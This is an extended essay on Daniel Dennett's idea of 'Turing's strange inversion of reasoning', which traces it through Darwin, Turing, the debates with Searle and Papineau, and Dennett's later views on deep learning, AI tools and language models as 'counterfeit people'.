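# Daniel Dennett on Turing's strange inversion of reasoning

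## Where the phrase comes from: Darwin and design without a designer

"Turing's strange inversion of reasoning" is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for the idea that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. He found the idea in the work of Alan Turing, the English mathematician whose 1936 paper on computable numbers laid the groundwork for the computer. Dennett took the phrase from a Victorian attack on Charles Darwin, whose idea he saw as parallel to Turing's. According to Dennett, people before Darwin assumed that a well-designed thing must come from a mind that understood the design, and people before Turing assumed that reliable calculation must come from someone who understood numbers. Dennett thought both had the order backwards, because skill comes first, in things that understand nothing, and understanding is a late product of it. He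 called such skill "competence without comprehension".

Dennett (1942–2024) taught for most of his career at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he co-directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. In books such as *Consciousness Explained* and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he argued that minds are physical things that evolved and need no special ingredient.

Dennett was quoting Darwin's critic well before he credited Turing with an inversion too. The passage appears in his short conference paper *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995). In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he complained of philosophers' hostility to artificial intelligence and Darwinism, in a sentence that the linguistics blog Language Log drew on for its post *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*. He presented the two inversions together in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), a paper in the *Proceedings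 of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) from the Academy's January 2009 colloquium on two centuries of Darwin. A version for general readers, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, followed in *The Atlantic* on 22 June 2012, the day before the centenary of Turing's birth.

Dennett's *Turing's Strange Inversion of Reasoning* was published twice in 2013, in the collection *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact* and in a Turing centenary issue of the magazine *Cybertalk*. It is probably the 2012 *Atlantic* essay again, perhaps with changes. The two printings are short, at five and four pages. Tufts University's list of Dennett's writings, *Publications*, includes a 2021 German translation that combines the title of the 2013 text with the subtitle of the *Atlantic* essay. The last text in the series is chapter 4 of Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*.

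### The critic and the complaint

Dennett called the critic Robert Beverley MacKenzie, putting the names in the wrong order, and dated the attack to 1868. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* describes a "poet and controversialist" who took a law degree at Cambridge and later published attacks on the church, the university and, anonymously, Darwin. His book, *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, came out in London in 1867 as the work of "a graduate of the University of Cambridge". The anonymity may be why Dennett, in 1995, credited the passage to an unsigned review in the *Athenaeum*, a literary weekly.

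Beverley wrote that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He said the whole system rests on the principle, which he put in capitals, that to make "a perfect and beautiful machine", "it is not requisite to know how ...". He concluded that Darwin, through "a strange inversion of reasoning", supposed that ignorance could take the place of wisdom in every feat of creation.

The phrase is older than Beverley's use of it. Eric Schliesser, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam and a former student of Dennett's, traced its history in *A Genealogy of Modernity and Dennett's Strange Inversion of Reasoning* (2018). The earliest use he could find is in an 1854 book on biblical prophecy by the clergyman Thomas Rawson Birks, who was arguing about how to interpret scripture, not about biology. Schliesser also thought that Dennett first used the phrase in 2003, but it already appears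 in Dennett's 1995 paper.

Beverley presumably reasoned that a machine is an arrangement of parts for a purpose, so whoever arranges the parts must know the purpose and what each part contributes. On this view, a theory in which the parts are arranged without any such knowledge is plainly absurd and needs no refuting. At least one contemporary agreed. *Mr. Darwin's Recent Inductions*, an unsigned 1868 article in the *Eclectic Review*, praises Beverley's book as an overwhelming confutation and repeats the line about the machine almost word for word. The reviewer's best example is the eye. A human mind presided over the making of the telescope, which is a poor imitation of the eye, yet if Darwin is right, "no mind presided" over the eye itself. The reviewer also objects that Darwin lacks evidence, since his pigeons vary but remain pigeons. That was a fair objection in 1868, and better evidence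 could settle it, but such evidence would not have persuaded someone who thought the theory absurd on its face.

In 1995, Dennett responded, "Exactly!" He thought that Beverley had understood the theory better than many of its friends and had described it accurately, including the words in capital letters. But he rejected the inference that the theory was false because it was strange. The belief that making something requires knowing how to make it is a generalisation from human workshops, where it is mostly true. *The Wesleyan Argus*' *Creation and Consciousness* (2015) reports a lecture that year in which he traced the belief to everyday experience and added that many people without any religion, including scientists, still find Darwin's idea repugnant.

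Darwin's answer to Beverley is the mechanism of natural selection. Living things vary, and offspring inherit some of the variations. More are born than can survive and breed. Those that happen to have helpful variations leave more descendants, so these variations spread and become the starting point for the next round of selection. No step requires foresight or knowledge of what an eye is for. Dennett called such a process algorithmic, meaning that it produces its results by repeating simple steps, whether or not anything understands them.

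Dennett was also answering an older and more important opponent, the English philosopher John Locke. Locke argued in 1690 that mind must have existed from eternity, because unthinking matter in motion, whatever else it brought about, "could never produce Thought". Dennett credited Darwin with "the complete destruction of Locke's argument", which gives Darwin alone too much credit. Natural selection explains how eyes and wings can exist without a designer, so Locke could not have based an argument on those. But his claim was about thinking, which a theory of how eyes came to be so well made does not yet explain, and Dennett needed Turing for that part.

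### Trickle-down, bubble-up and the crane

Dennett called the view that Darwin overturned the trickle-down theory of creation. It holds that everything, from human beings to ants, pebbles and raindrops, is the work of something more exalted than itself, with an all-knowing God at the top who, Dennett observed, looks remarkably like a human being. In the bubble-up theory that replaced it, the simplest self-copying things come first and everything cleverer develops from them. Dennett described this process as lifting in "Design Space", an imaginary space of all possible designs in which the more intricate and capable ones are higher up. Each round of selection raises some lineage a little, and the next round builds on that gain.

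Sceptics have always replied that some particular marvel is too high to reach in this way. They hope to find what Dennett called a skyhook, a force or process that hangs from nothing and has mind in it from the start, which breaks the rule that all design ultimately comes from mindless processes. A crane also does heavy lifting, but it stands on the ground. It is a feature that locally speeds up the slow basic process of natural selection and can itself be shown to be a product of that process.

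Dennett's main biological example of a crane is endosymbiosis. At some point one simple cell took in another and kept it alive instead of breaking it down for materials. Each partner gained at once from more than a billion years of the other's separate evolution, and the result was the complex type of cell that makes up animals and plants. None of this required a plan, although from a distance it looks like a leap that no gradual process could make. Sex, language and culture are also cranes. Dennett also mentioned tobacco plants that glow in the dark because they carry firefly genes. These plants could not have arisen without human help, so they did have an intelligent designer, a human working in a laboratory. Dennett accepted that intelligent design exists but thought it arrived very late.

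According to Dennett, people who go looking for skyhooks keep discovering cranes. The argument is inductive, so a long run of such discoveries makes a skyhook unlikely but cannot rule one out. His definition is also a little loose, since it admits cranes that are only "retrospectively explicable", and explanations after the fact are easy to come up with. In 1976 the journalist Tom Bethell complained that biologists first called natural selection blind and blundering, then compared it to a poet, a composer, even Shakespeare, which brought back the creativity they had thrown out. He concluded that something was very wrong with such an idea. Dennett answered, "Or something very, very right". On the bubble-up theory both descriptions can be true, because the first describes the process and the second describes its results.

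### Reasons that nobody has

The *Eclectic* reviewer also used the example of the honeycomb, quoting Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid had said that when a bee builds geometrically, the geometry is not in the bee but in the "Great Geometrician" who made all things. Darwin's account began with a Mexican bee, the *Melipona*, which already builds roughly spherical cells. If it made them truly spherical and equal in size, arranged them in level layers, and kept the right distance from its fellow workers, neighbouring spheres would intersect. Six-sided prisms would form where they met, and the bee would only have to lengthen these to hold its honey. The reviewer counted five assumptions here and found them comic. Darwin's point was that each was a small change to something insects already do. The reviewer was partly right, because a possible route does not prove that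 bees took it. But Darwin had described a possible route, which Beverley had declared unthinkable.

Dennett could agree with Reid that the geometry is not in the bee, but he denied that it has to be in some other head. The comb has its shape because that shape saves wax, and this was a reason before anyone had thought of it. Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. His 2009 paper illustrates them with the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in the water, shown next to a diagram of a lobster trap. The two do the same kind of job, and the reasons for their features are strikingly alike. People worked out the reasons for the trap's features, or most of them, and somebody wrote them down in a patent application. The reasons for the sieve's features appear nowhere, neither in the larva's brain nor in the process of selection that favoured one design over another.

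The harsher example is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and soon pushes the host's eggs over the edge, so that it gets all the food the foster parents bring. The rationale is clear, but the chick, as Dennett put it, "has no Need to Know"; it benefits just by following the routine. He thought that some observers of animals, the romantics, credit a creature with far more understanding than its behaviour requires, while the killjoys, in reaction, credit it with too little. In his view, only experiments on each species can find the actual limits.

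In his 2017 book, Dennett calls natural selection "an automatic reason-finder" and says there were reasons "long before there were reason-representers" (both quoted in *Dennett's Project*, the Christian Research Institute's review of the book). One may doubt whether a reason that nobody has is a reason at all, rather than only a cause. The best support for calling it a reason is the comparison with the trap. If "this part keeps the catch from getting out" gives the reason for a feature of the trap, it is hard to see why an equally true statement of the same kind about the sieve should fail to give a reason just because no larva has thought it.

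Talk of a feature's design depends on natural selection being the right explanation of that feature, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied. Fodor accepted that species descend from earlier species but held that nobody knows how adaptations arise. Dennett saw a danger of circular reasoning in calling an organ excellent because selection made it and then crediting selection because the organ is excellent. He answered that engineers can measure the sharpness of an eagle's sight or an owl's hearing without assuming anything about where they came from. Such measurements avoid the circularity but don't show that selection produced the organs, and for that Dennett relied on the rest of evolutionary biology.

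### What makes an inversion strange

Dennett used the phrase throughout the 2017 book and never defined it. Schliesser worked out a definition from the way he applied it to Darwin and Turing. Slightly reworded, it has three steps:

1. People may think that some basic property, structure or cause X is necessary to explain certain observed properties Y.
2. X has at least some intelligence, mind or purpose, and Y typically has none. Where Y is itself a living thing or a mind, X has more of these than Y.
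3. In reality, it takes Y to explain X.

Darwin fits if X is a designing intelligence and Y is the organisation of living things. People thought that only such an intelligence could account for organisms so well made. They also thought the designer had more mind than anything it designed, which is the second form of step 2. Darwin's theory reverses the explanation, since the designing intelligences that we know of, our own, exist because organisms evolved brains. X has to be designing intelligence in general, because evolution is supposed to explain the kind of thing God was meant to be a supreme case of, not the God of the trickle-down theory. Beverley's sentence about the machine gives only half of the inversion, the removal of the knowing maker from the start of the story. Step 3 gives the other half by putting makers at the end. Dennett had both halves in mind when he wrote of replacing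 a "mind-first vision" of creation with a "mind-last" one.

The pattern is much older than Darwin. Schliesser found it in the Roman poet Lucretius and in Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, who complained that belief in purposes in nature "turns Nature completely upside down" by taking causes for effects. Neither could explain in any detail how mindless causes produce an eye or a hand, as Darwin later could, so a reader who found the inversion incredible had little reason to change his mind.

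Dennett described a third strange inversion, which he took from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. When one event regularly follows another, we feel an expectation and mistake that feeling for a necessity in the world. Schliesser held that this is a different schema, because the supposed cause is no more intelligent than what it explains. Dennett (2018) agreed in *Comment on Schliesser*, calling Darwin's and Turing's inversions siblings and Hume's "a second cousin, perhaps".

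## Whether comprehension can be built out of competence

A machine that adds correctly without knowing what addition is shows that skill can exist without understanding. It does not show where understanding comes from, and Dennett had to say where if he was to answer Locke, who held that unthinking matter could never produce thought. He gave his answer in pieces, over several texts. Put together, it is an argument with three premises:

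1. Machines can be competent without comprehending what they do.
2. Competences stack, each level using the one below it as a part.
3. Comprehension is nothing beyond enough competence of the right kinds.

If all three are true, comprehension can arise from parts that have none.

Turing's 1936 paper supports the first two premises. It describes an imaginary device, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. Such a machine can do arithmetic although its rules need not mention numbers. Turing designed the universal machine, which can do the work of any other, by using short tables of rules as steps in longer ones. Most of Dennett's opponents accept this. The dispute is about premise 3, since skills built from simpler skills might never amount to comprehension, however many there are.

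Dennett did not always word that premise strongly enough for his purpose. In a talk for Big Think, he called comprehension an effect of multiple competences, not a source. But an effect can be distinct from its cause, as smoke is from fire, so someone who thinks brains produce understanding as a further ingredient could agree with him. He went further in his 2012 essay, where he wrote of assembling clever parts into "competences that deserve to be called comprehending", which leaves no further ingredient to add.

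### "Sorta" understanding

The 2012 essay starts at the bottom of the stack, with a computer's processor. The processor does not know what addition is, but it reliably adds two numbers on command and puts the sum in the right place. Dennett said that it "sorta" understands addition. A few levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for transmission errors and fixing them. Higher still, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger, and Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, sorta understands the questions it answers.

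An engineer needs two descriptions of each level of a system, one of how its parts fit together and one of what it does for the level above. A chess programmer can treat "add these numbers" as a single step because the processor adds well enough. If a part had to understand its task fully before anyone could build with it, every mind would need smaller minds inside it, and those would need smaller ones again. If parts can instead "sorta" understand their tasks, as Dennett puts it, each level can be a little less capable than the one above, down to parts so simple that they need no understanding at all.

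Dennett compared building comprehension out of competence to Darwin's gradualism. Before there were mammals there were sorta mammals, and no principled line divides a sorta ape from an ape. He found no such line in human understanding either. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands her sentence. She may know that doctors look after sick people but have no idea what a medical degree is. Dennett said he sorta understood E=mc² in the same way.

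But the child has some of an adult's knowledge and can acquire the rest, while the processor adds without knowing anything about addition. A sceptic will say that "sorta" means "partly" when Dennett applies it to the child and "as if" when he applies it to the processor. Dennett would deny that there are two meanings, because he thought that a thing comes to understand by doing more and more of what an understander does. That is premise 3, so his use of "sorta" relies on the premise and cannot be evidence for it.

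To keep track of what each level does, Dennett used the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to rescue its queen because it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat, without knowing anything about the code. Dennett applied the stance to everything from bacteria to the circuits in an astronomer's brain. Whether these systems really have beliefs, or it is only convenient to talk as if they do, depends on what a belief is. Dennett had long held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail. People who think a belief is a further fact about what goes on inside the system can agree that the stance is useful without concluding anything about comprehension.

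### Why comprehension should be no exception

Dennett made his positive case for premise 3 in the 2009 paper. Living cells contain trillions of what he called protein robots. Some are motor proteins that haul loads, and others proofread, snip and join. None of them is alive or understands anything, yet their work makes up the competences of living things. "Why should comprehension itself be the lone exception?" he asked. He added that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all.

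This induction has some force, since it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that comprehension alone needs a special ingredient. But Dennett assumes that comprehension is a competence when he refers to the "other" necessary competences of life. Breathing and digestion are things that organisms do, and once biologists have explained how the parts do them, nothing remains to explain. Comprehension belongs in the same category if it is also something that organisms do. His opponents deny that it is, so for them breathing and digestion are the wrong sort of cases to generalize from.

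In the same paper Dennett used partial comprehension against the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who had argued that naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God, undermines itself. Plantinga reasoned that if naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, our minds are unlikely to be reliable guides to truth, because selection rewards behaviour, whatever the beliefs behind it. In one of his examples, an early human runs from a tiger because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the best way to do so. He is as likely to survive as someone who runs out of fear. Plantinga concluded that anyone who sees that our minds are probably unreliable has a reason to distrust every belief they produce, including naturalism and evolution, so nobody can rationally accept both.

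Dennett rejected the claim about probability. Across the vertebrates, hearts pump reliably, and eyes and ears reliably gather information about distant things, because animals that get this information right generally do better than those that get it wrong. A sceptic could answer that no gradual path leads from such organs to true belief, since a creature either has a full-blown mind or has none. Dennett drew on Turing to reply that computers discriminate, predict and analyse without having full-blown minds, so they are "undeniable examples" of the halfway stages that the sceptic says cannot exist.

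Dennett's reply to Plantinga is better on perception than on theory. Confused beliefs like those of the man with the tiger might save him once, but a brain that produced them would need a new lucky confusion for every new danger. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own sake. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, such as people's flattering views of themselves, met their criteria. This does not show that brains fit for finding food and avoiding tigers are reliable about God or the origin of species. Dennett relied on culture for that, saying that its tools for thinking and recording had improved our belief-forming competences by orders of magnitude. His computer examples show that a device can track truths in part, which is enough against Plantinga, whose argument concerns reliability.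 Dennett also wanted them to show partial *comprehension*, but they do so only for someone who already accepts premise 3.

### Searle's room and the "mind creationists"

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle proposed what amounts to a counterexample to that premise. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with characters on them. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules to copy out other characters, and passes those back. The rules are a computer program good enough that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is answering, yet Searle understands none of the exchange. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it does not understand Chinese either.

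Dennett answered that Searle had looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man in the room does the work of the processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system. Dennett made the same point in a 2019 conversation with the philosopher Henry Shevlin, recorded in Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*. He said that a cuckoo's eyes understand nothing, and neither do the individual parts of its brain, but the cuckoo has some understanding. In *Consciousness Explained* he had complained that Searle's story hides the size of the program. To hold a real conversation, the program would need many layers, with knowledge of the world and of the person it was talking to. Readers picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, judge correctly that nothing there understands, and apply that judgment to something far more complicated.

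Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. Then there would be no system apart from him, and he would still not know a word of Chinese. A defender of Dennett can say that Searle would be running a process whose results he cannot use in his own thinking, much as people cannot inspect how they parse their own language. Neither side seems able to win the argument this way. Searle's ignorance does not prove that the system is ignorant, since wholes often have abilities that their parts lack. But the systems answer shows only that the room might understand, and one needs premise 3 to conclude that it does.

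Dennett's ruder answer was to call some participants in the debate about consciousness "mind creationists". The term appears in the abstract of a lecture he gave on 14 January 2009, two days before the colloquium behind the PNAS paper and under the same title. The paper applies it to those who think that some aspects of human minds are forever out of reach of "the long upward trudge of Turing machines", with Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose as the best-known cases.

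The label "mind creationist" compares people who reject machine understanding with creationists, who say they cannot imagine how blind steps could produce an eye. That failure of imagination has been a poor guide to what evolution can do, so the comparison is fair to anyone whose only reason for rejecting machine understanding is that it seems incredible. It fits the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris almost literally, since by Dennett's account he accepted natural selection wholeheartedly and still thought that human minds needed the help of a Christian God. It fits Searle badly, because he held that brains cause minds and that we ourselves are machines that think. He denied only that running a program is enough to produce a mind, whatever the program runs on, just as a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He may be mistaken, but he gives a reason that doesn't depend on a skyhook,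 and calling him a mind creationist does not answer it.

Gradualism does not settle the matter either. Dennett told Shevlin that speciation is a real event that nobody can date without being arbitrary, often not even to the century, because only what happens many generations later determines whether two populations have separated permanently. A very large difference can therefore exist without a sharp line, and Dennett agreed, since he wanted Darwin's gradualism to explain the difference between an ape and an apple. But a gradual path does not show that its end is the same in kind as its beginning. The single-celled ancestor of apes and apple trees was not even slightly an ape. By the same reasoning, a processor need not understand anything, even slightly, for a mind to be possible at the top of the stack. Dennett could have given up sorta understanding at the bottom without losing his conclusion,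 but he still needed evidence that the path reaches the top. Searle thinks that programs are like a series of portraits that look more and more like the sitter but get no closer to breathing. Dennett thinks that understanding is more like breathing itself, something done by the right arrangement of parts.

### The zebra and the human exception

Dennett held that understanding comes in degrees, with no principled dividing line, but in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* he attributed little of it to animals. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, drew attention to his rule that where competence alone explains what we observe in animals, we should not "indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism". She called the rule Dennett's Canon, after a similar one by the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, and read the book as concluding that only humans have genuine comprehension.

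The British philosopher David Papineau attacked Dennett's view in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2017. On that view, a person running from a predator can comprehend why, while a zebra running from a lion only reacts, by instinct or by a kind of learning without comprehension. Papineau called Dennett a "very grudging" reductionist, "constitutionally disinclined to give credit to the powers of the mind". The two men then exchanged two rounds of letters in the paper. *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, summarises the quarrel. Coyne doubted that anyone could find out whether a zebra understands why it is fleeing.

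Experiments could address part of the question. A zebra might understand that the lion is a threat and that running gets it away, and researchers could test for this by seeing how its behaviour changes when the danger changes. Considering "there is a lion" as its reason for running, and weighing that against other reasons, is a separate ability. A zebra could have the first ability without the second, and on Dennett's own principles that ought to count as some degree of understanding.

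Papineau also objected, in *Competence without comprehension*, that Dennett attributed too little of modern culture to people who know which means will achieve which ends, when most social scientists think that advanced culture depends on such knowledge. According to the review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Dennett held that most of what humans do to stay alive and cope with one another is also competence without comprehension. So he thought that comprehension is rare even in humans, although almost all of it occurs in them.

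Clatterbuck asked how comprehension could have developed. Dennett sorted minds into four kinds. Darwinian creatures have fixed, inborn responses. Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures try out actions in an internal model before risking them in the world. Gregorian creatures, perhaps only humans, also have thinking tools such as words and can think about the models themselves. Clatterbuck found a gap at the Popperian stage. What selects the best of the model's predictions if the animal is not yet acting and no inner judge looks at them?

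Her larger worry was about the last step, which Dennett explained by the arrival of words. Words are useful only to creatures that cooperate and can grasp the relations the words stand for. If our ancestors comprehended such relations before they had words, then comprehension did not come from language, and Dennett should allow that other animals may have it. If our ancestors did not comprehend them, it is unclear how they could have begun to use words, or how words could have produced comprehension. She called this the "chicken and egg" problem.

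Dennett (2018) conceded a lot in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admitting that he had "skimped" on the transitions and calling his four creatures cartoons. To fill the Popperian gap, he suggested that feelings rank the options, with an anticipated action carrying a good or bad "smell" before the animal has examined it. A rat that has been sick once after eating something avoids that food from then on. He wrote that the rat has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", and experimenters can easily trick it. He defended his view of language, arguing that cooperation, shared attention and crude imitation could have evolved together, each helping the others along, with comprehension as a slow result of talking rather than a condition for it. Children learn to talk in much that order. This is a possible route, which Dennett offered as a sketch. In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) agreed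 with a second critic who wanted the transitions filled in.

He also defended the canon as a matter of method, arguing that because competence without comprehension is everywhere in nature, researchers should assume that chimpanzees lack human-level comprehension until evidence shows otherwise. This is reasonable advice, but a starting assumption cannot support the claim that animals do lack comprehension. It is also a strange default for someone who thinks that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species".

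When Shevlin asked in 2019 whether sharp divisions between kinds of creature conflicted with his gradualism, Dennett said that there was "a real tension", and that thresholds always come with many intermediate cases. He also credited the cuckoo with what he called behavioural comprehension, the product of many layers of competence. In the same answer he said that even the adult cuckoo does not understand what she is doing when she waits for the hosts to leave and slips her egg into their nest. These statements are consistent only if behavioural comprehension is different from understanding what one is doing. The cuckoo handles her situation well and flexibly, but, as Dennett put it, she "can't explain anything".

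Dennett seems to have had explaining in mind all along when he reserved full comprehension for humans. He had written to Schliesser that if there is a great divide between us and the other apes, our side consists of people who know a great deal, know that they know it, and can compare notes. In *Comment on “Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?”*, Dennett (2020) accepted that he tied comprehension to the practices of explaining and persuading. These require language, so on this definition only humans comprehend fully. This makes the tension much milder, because many animals understand by degrees in the behavioural sense, while the ability to give and ask for reasons rises steeply in one species. But human uniqueness now follows largely from the choice of definition, and a defender of the zebra can reasonably ask why explaining should be the measure.

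The definition also gives some content to "the right kinds" of competence in premise 3, but it raises a difficulty. Dennett's 2020 comment was a reply to the philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk, who argued in *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?* (2019) that Dennett's theory of memes, units of culture that spread by copying, assumes the meaning it ought to explain. Grabarczyk described British friends who saw the word *kurczaki* ("chickens") on a shop window in Poland, liked the sound and began using it for anything bizarre, copying the word without its meaning. Dennett granted that his treatment of meaning had been perfunctory, and replied that use and correction keep meanings stable much as they do pronunciation. He also granted that there are thousands of skills that nobody could pass on without comprehension, because teachers have to teach them explicitly and students have to work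 at them. So once comprehension exists, it is a source of some competence.

Dennett valued language partly because it carries messages intact through people who only half understand them. Explanations can be passed on this way too. A student can repeat a proof perfectly and be lost at the first question about it, so giving an explanation doesn't prove that someone understands it. Dennett wrote that some students understand a technique deeply while others settle for "workaday fluency". The difference is presumably how well they cope when the question changes, which is itself a competence and comes in degrees.

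## What the idea led Dennett to say about artificial intelligence

Dennett drew two conclusions about artificial intelligence from Turing's inversion. If comprehension is made of competence, engineers could in principle build it. And if competence can exist without comprehension, a machine's impressive performance does not prove that it understands anything. He held both views for the rest of his life. In 2012 he was defending them against people who thought machine understanding was impossible, but from 2015 he argued mainly with people who thought it had arrived or soon would.

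### Learning machines and competing neurons

In his 2012 essay, Dennett wrote that robots had not reached "real" understanding, "but we are getting closer". He didn't say how close or when they might reach it. He did address the awkward objection that intelligent programmers write the programs, so Turing and his successors seem to take God's place in a trickle-down story. Dennett answered that machines can learn. Turing had explained in 1950 that a machine can keep its basic rules fixed while it changes others that hold only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Dennett thought such machines could go on redesigning themselves until they left their original designer far behind.

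A year later he was more interested in how brains differ from ordinary computers. In a 2013 talk in Oxford, *If Brains Are Computers, What Kind of Computers Are They?*, he still insisted that brains are computers, because they take information in and give control out. But in ordinary software a control system allocates processing time and power, so no part has to compete for them. Dennett called such designs "Politburo architectures", a term he borrowed from the writer Eric Baum, and said that brains have nothing of the kind. Neurons descend from single cells that survived on their own for over a billion years, and he suggested that they still compete for work, since a neuron without work dies. That would explain why brains reorganise themselves so readily. When experimenters sewed two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks, the area of cortex that represented them shrank, and the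 monkey's brain put the freed neurons to other uses.

Dennett also passed on a worry from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose book he admired but disagreed with. AI researchers had put off problems such as energy capture and self-repair, since a chess program gets its energy from a wall socket. Deacon thought that putting these problems off would lead to the wrong architecture for a mind. One reader of the published transcript replied that programmers can write competing parts into software and run them on ordinary hardware. Turing's universal machine supports this reply, because it can carry out a disorderly procedure as well as an orderly one. So the talk gives a reason to expect that a mind will be hard to build in the usual way, but not that it will be impossible. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, Dennett still championed the view of the brain as a computer, though one very different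 from a laptop.

### Fabrics without agents

Deep learning came to dominate AI in the 2010s. In this method, a network of many layers of simple units adjusts its own connections as it processes large amounts of data. Dennett had followed earlier work on neural networks and thought he knew its limits. He told Shevlin in 2019 that the success of deep learning had left him "pretty much gobsmacked".

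Deep learning suited Dennett's general outlook well. In hand-written AI, often called "good old-fashioned AI", programmers who understood a task wrote down rules for doing it. In deep learning nobody writes the rules, and often nobody can say afterwards what they are. In a public debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, published as a transcript in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Dennett said that early researchers had divided into those who tried to simulate human thought and those who wanted results by any means. By his account, the first group ended up with creaky models, while the second ended up with deep learning, which may be closer to what brains do.

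Yet he gave the new systems limited credit. He told Shevlin that they were "fabrics" with amazing properties, and that someone still had to tailor them into agents. He thought Google Translate had stunning competence but "no comprehension yet", and that Watson, IBM's quiz champion, was to a genuine artificial general intelligence roughly what an abacus is to Watson. In the debate with Chalmers, he put Watson at "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said conscious AI was possible in principle, but "we're not going to see it". He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose.

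Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, called current AI "parasitic on human intelligence" because it extracted patterns from whatever people had already produced. He thought it did not yet have the goals, or the capacity for self-criticism and innovation, that would let it "transcend" its databases. It also could not be moved by reasons, and Dennett considered the ability to be moved by reasons the mark of an agent. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of his 2017 book, reports a similar view in the book, that computers lack the autonomy and the social practices that nurtured comprehension in people.

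This diagnosis fits his theory, since he tied full comprehension to giving and asking for reasons. But he did not derive his estimates of distance from anything, and he used Watson as the reference point. Chalmers said during the debate that Watson was an exercise in knowledge engineering, a large database with good retrieval methods, and that people were now excited about machine learning. Dennett agreed that machine learning was different in kind, but he kept measuring the distance from Watson.

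### Tools mistaken for colleagues

Dennett thought real machine agents were far off, so he worried more about people who believed they had already met one. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) treated the Singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over, as a distraction from the real danger of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He repeated the warning in "The age of post-intelligent design" (title as listed by Tufts University), the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. In *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, Maden (2024) quotes the book's version of the warning, that we will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and hand them authority too early.

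In the 2015 essay, Dennett held that if Watson turned out to be better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and that whether it could think was "beside the point". Overrating a tool's comprehension still matters, probably because people treat comprehension as a guide to competence they have not yet seen. A doctor who understands a disease can usually cope with a patient who fits no textbook case, so patients trust the doctor even in cases where they have no record to go on. A program's good record gives no such assurance about cases unlike those in the record. Someone who still holds the assumption Turing overturned, that competence comes from comprehension, will see the program do well, conclude that it understands, and then trust it with things it cannot do.

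Dennett had seen how easily people reach that conclusion. He had worked with the roboticist Rodney Brooks at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot that in his opinion was never "within a country mile of being conscious". Its eyes followed visitors across the room. Its arm was clamped to a bench, but the joints were springy and it did not feel like a machine's. That feel was enough to make one of his teaching assistants scream "It's alive!" when she shook its hand.

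Dennett's remedies were mostly legal. He wanted makers to list their systems' known gaps, as drug companies list side effects, and he wanted the state to license operators. Candidates for a licence would take a reversed Turing test, which tests the judge instead of the machine, and would pass only by finding the system's weaknesses. In the 2017 book he wanted prison for people who create or use an AI that impersonates a human being. His slogan was "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues". He thought that a robot, unlike a colleague, could not take responsibility, even if it understood every clause of a contract it signed. Locking up or dismantling a robot is not much of a penalty if its owner can restore it from a backup, so its promises are not credible.

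Chalmers doubted that the line between tools and colleagues would hold. He gave the example of navigation software, which at first only showed drivers a route, until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself. Markets and armies, he argued, would have much stronger reasons to remove the human. He added that a system needs only goals and the power to achieve them to be dangerous, conscious or not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a similar question, asking whether there was any middle ground between conscious entities and tools. Dennett conceded that there could be very intelligent systems that were not conscious in any interesting way.

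Dennett could hardly have denied that a program might pursue an end without understanding what it is doing. A cuckoo chick does so ruthlessly, and a program that runs a trading desk could too. Competence without comprehension covers acting as well as calculating, so "tool or colleague" leaves out a kind of agent that his own theory predicts. His only answer to Chalmers's point about incentives was that if Chalmers was right, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

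### Counterfeit people

Language models changed Dennett's tone. In the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he said that they were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me", and that he had been giving almost all his energy to the subject for months. In *The Atlantic* that May, he had called the new artificial talkers "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". People rely on being able to tell whom they are dealing with. If anyone can produce fake people who pass for real ones, he argued, then testimony and evidence, on which civilisation depends, lose their value.

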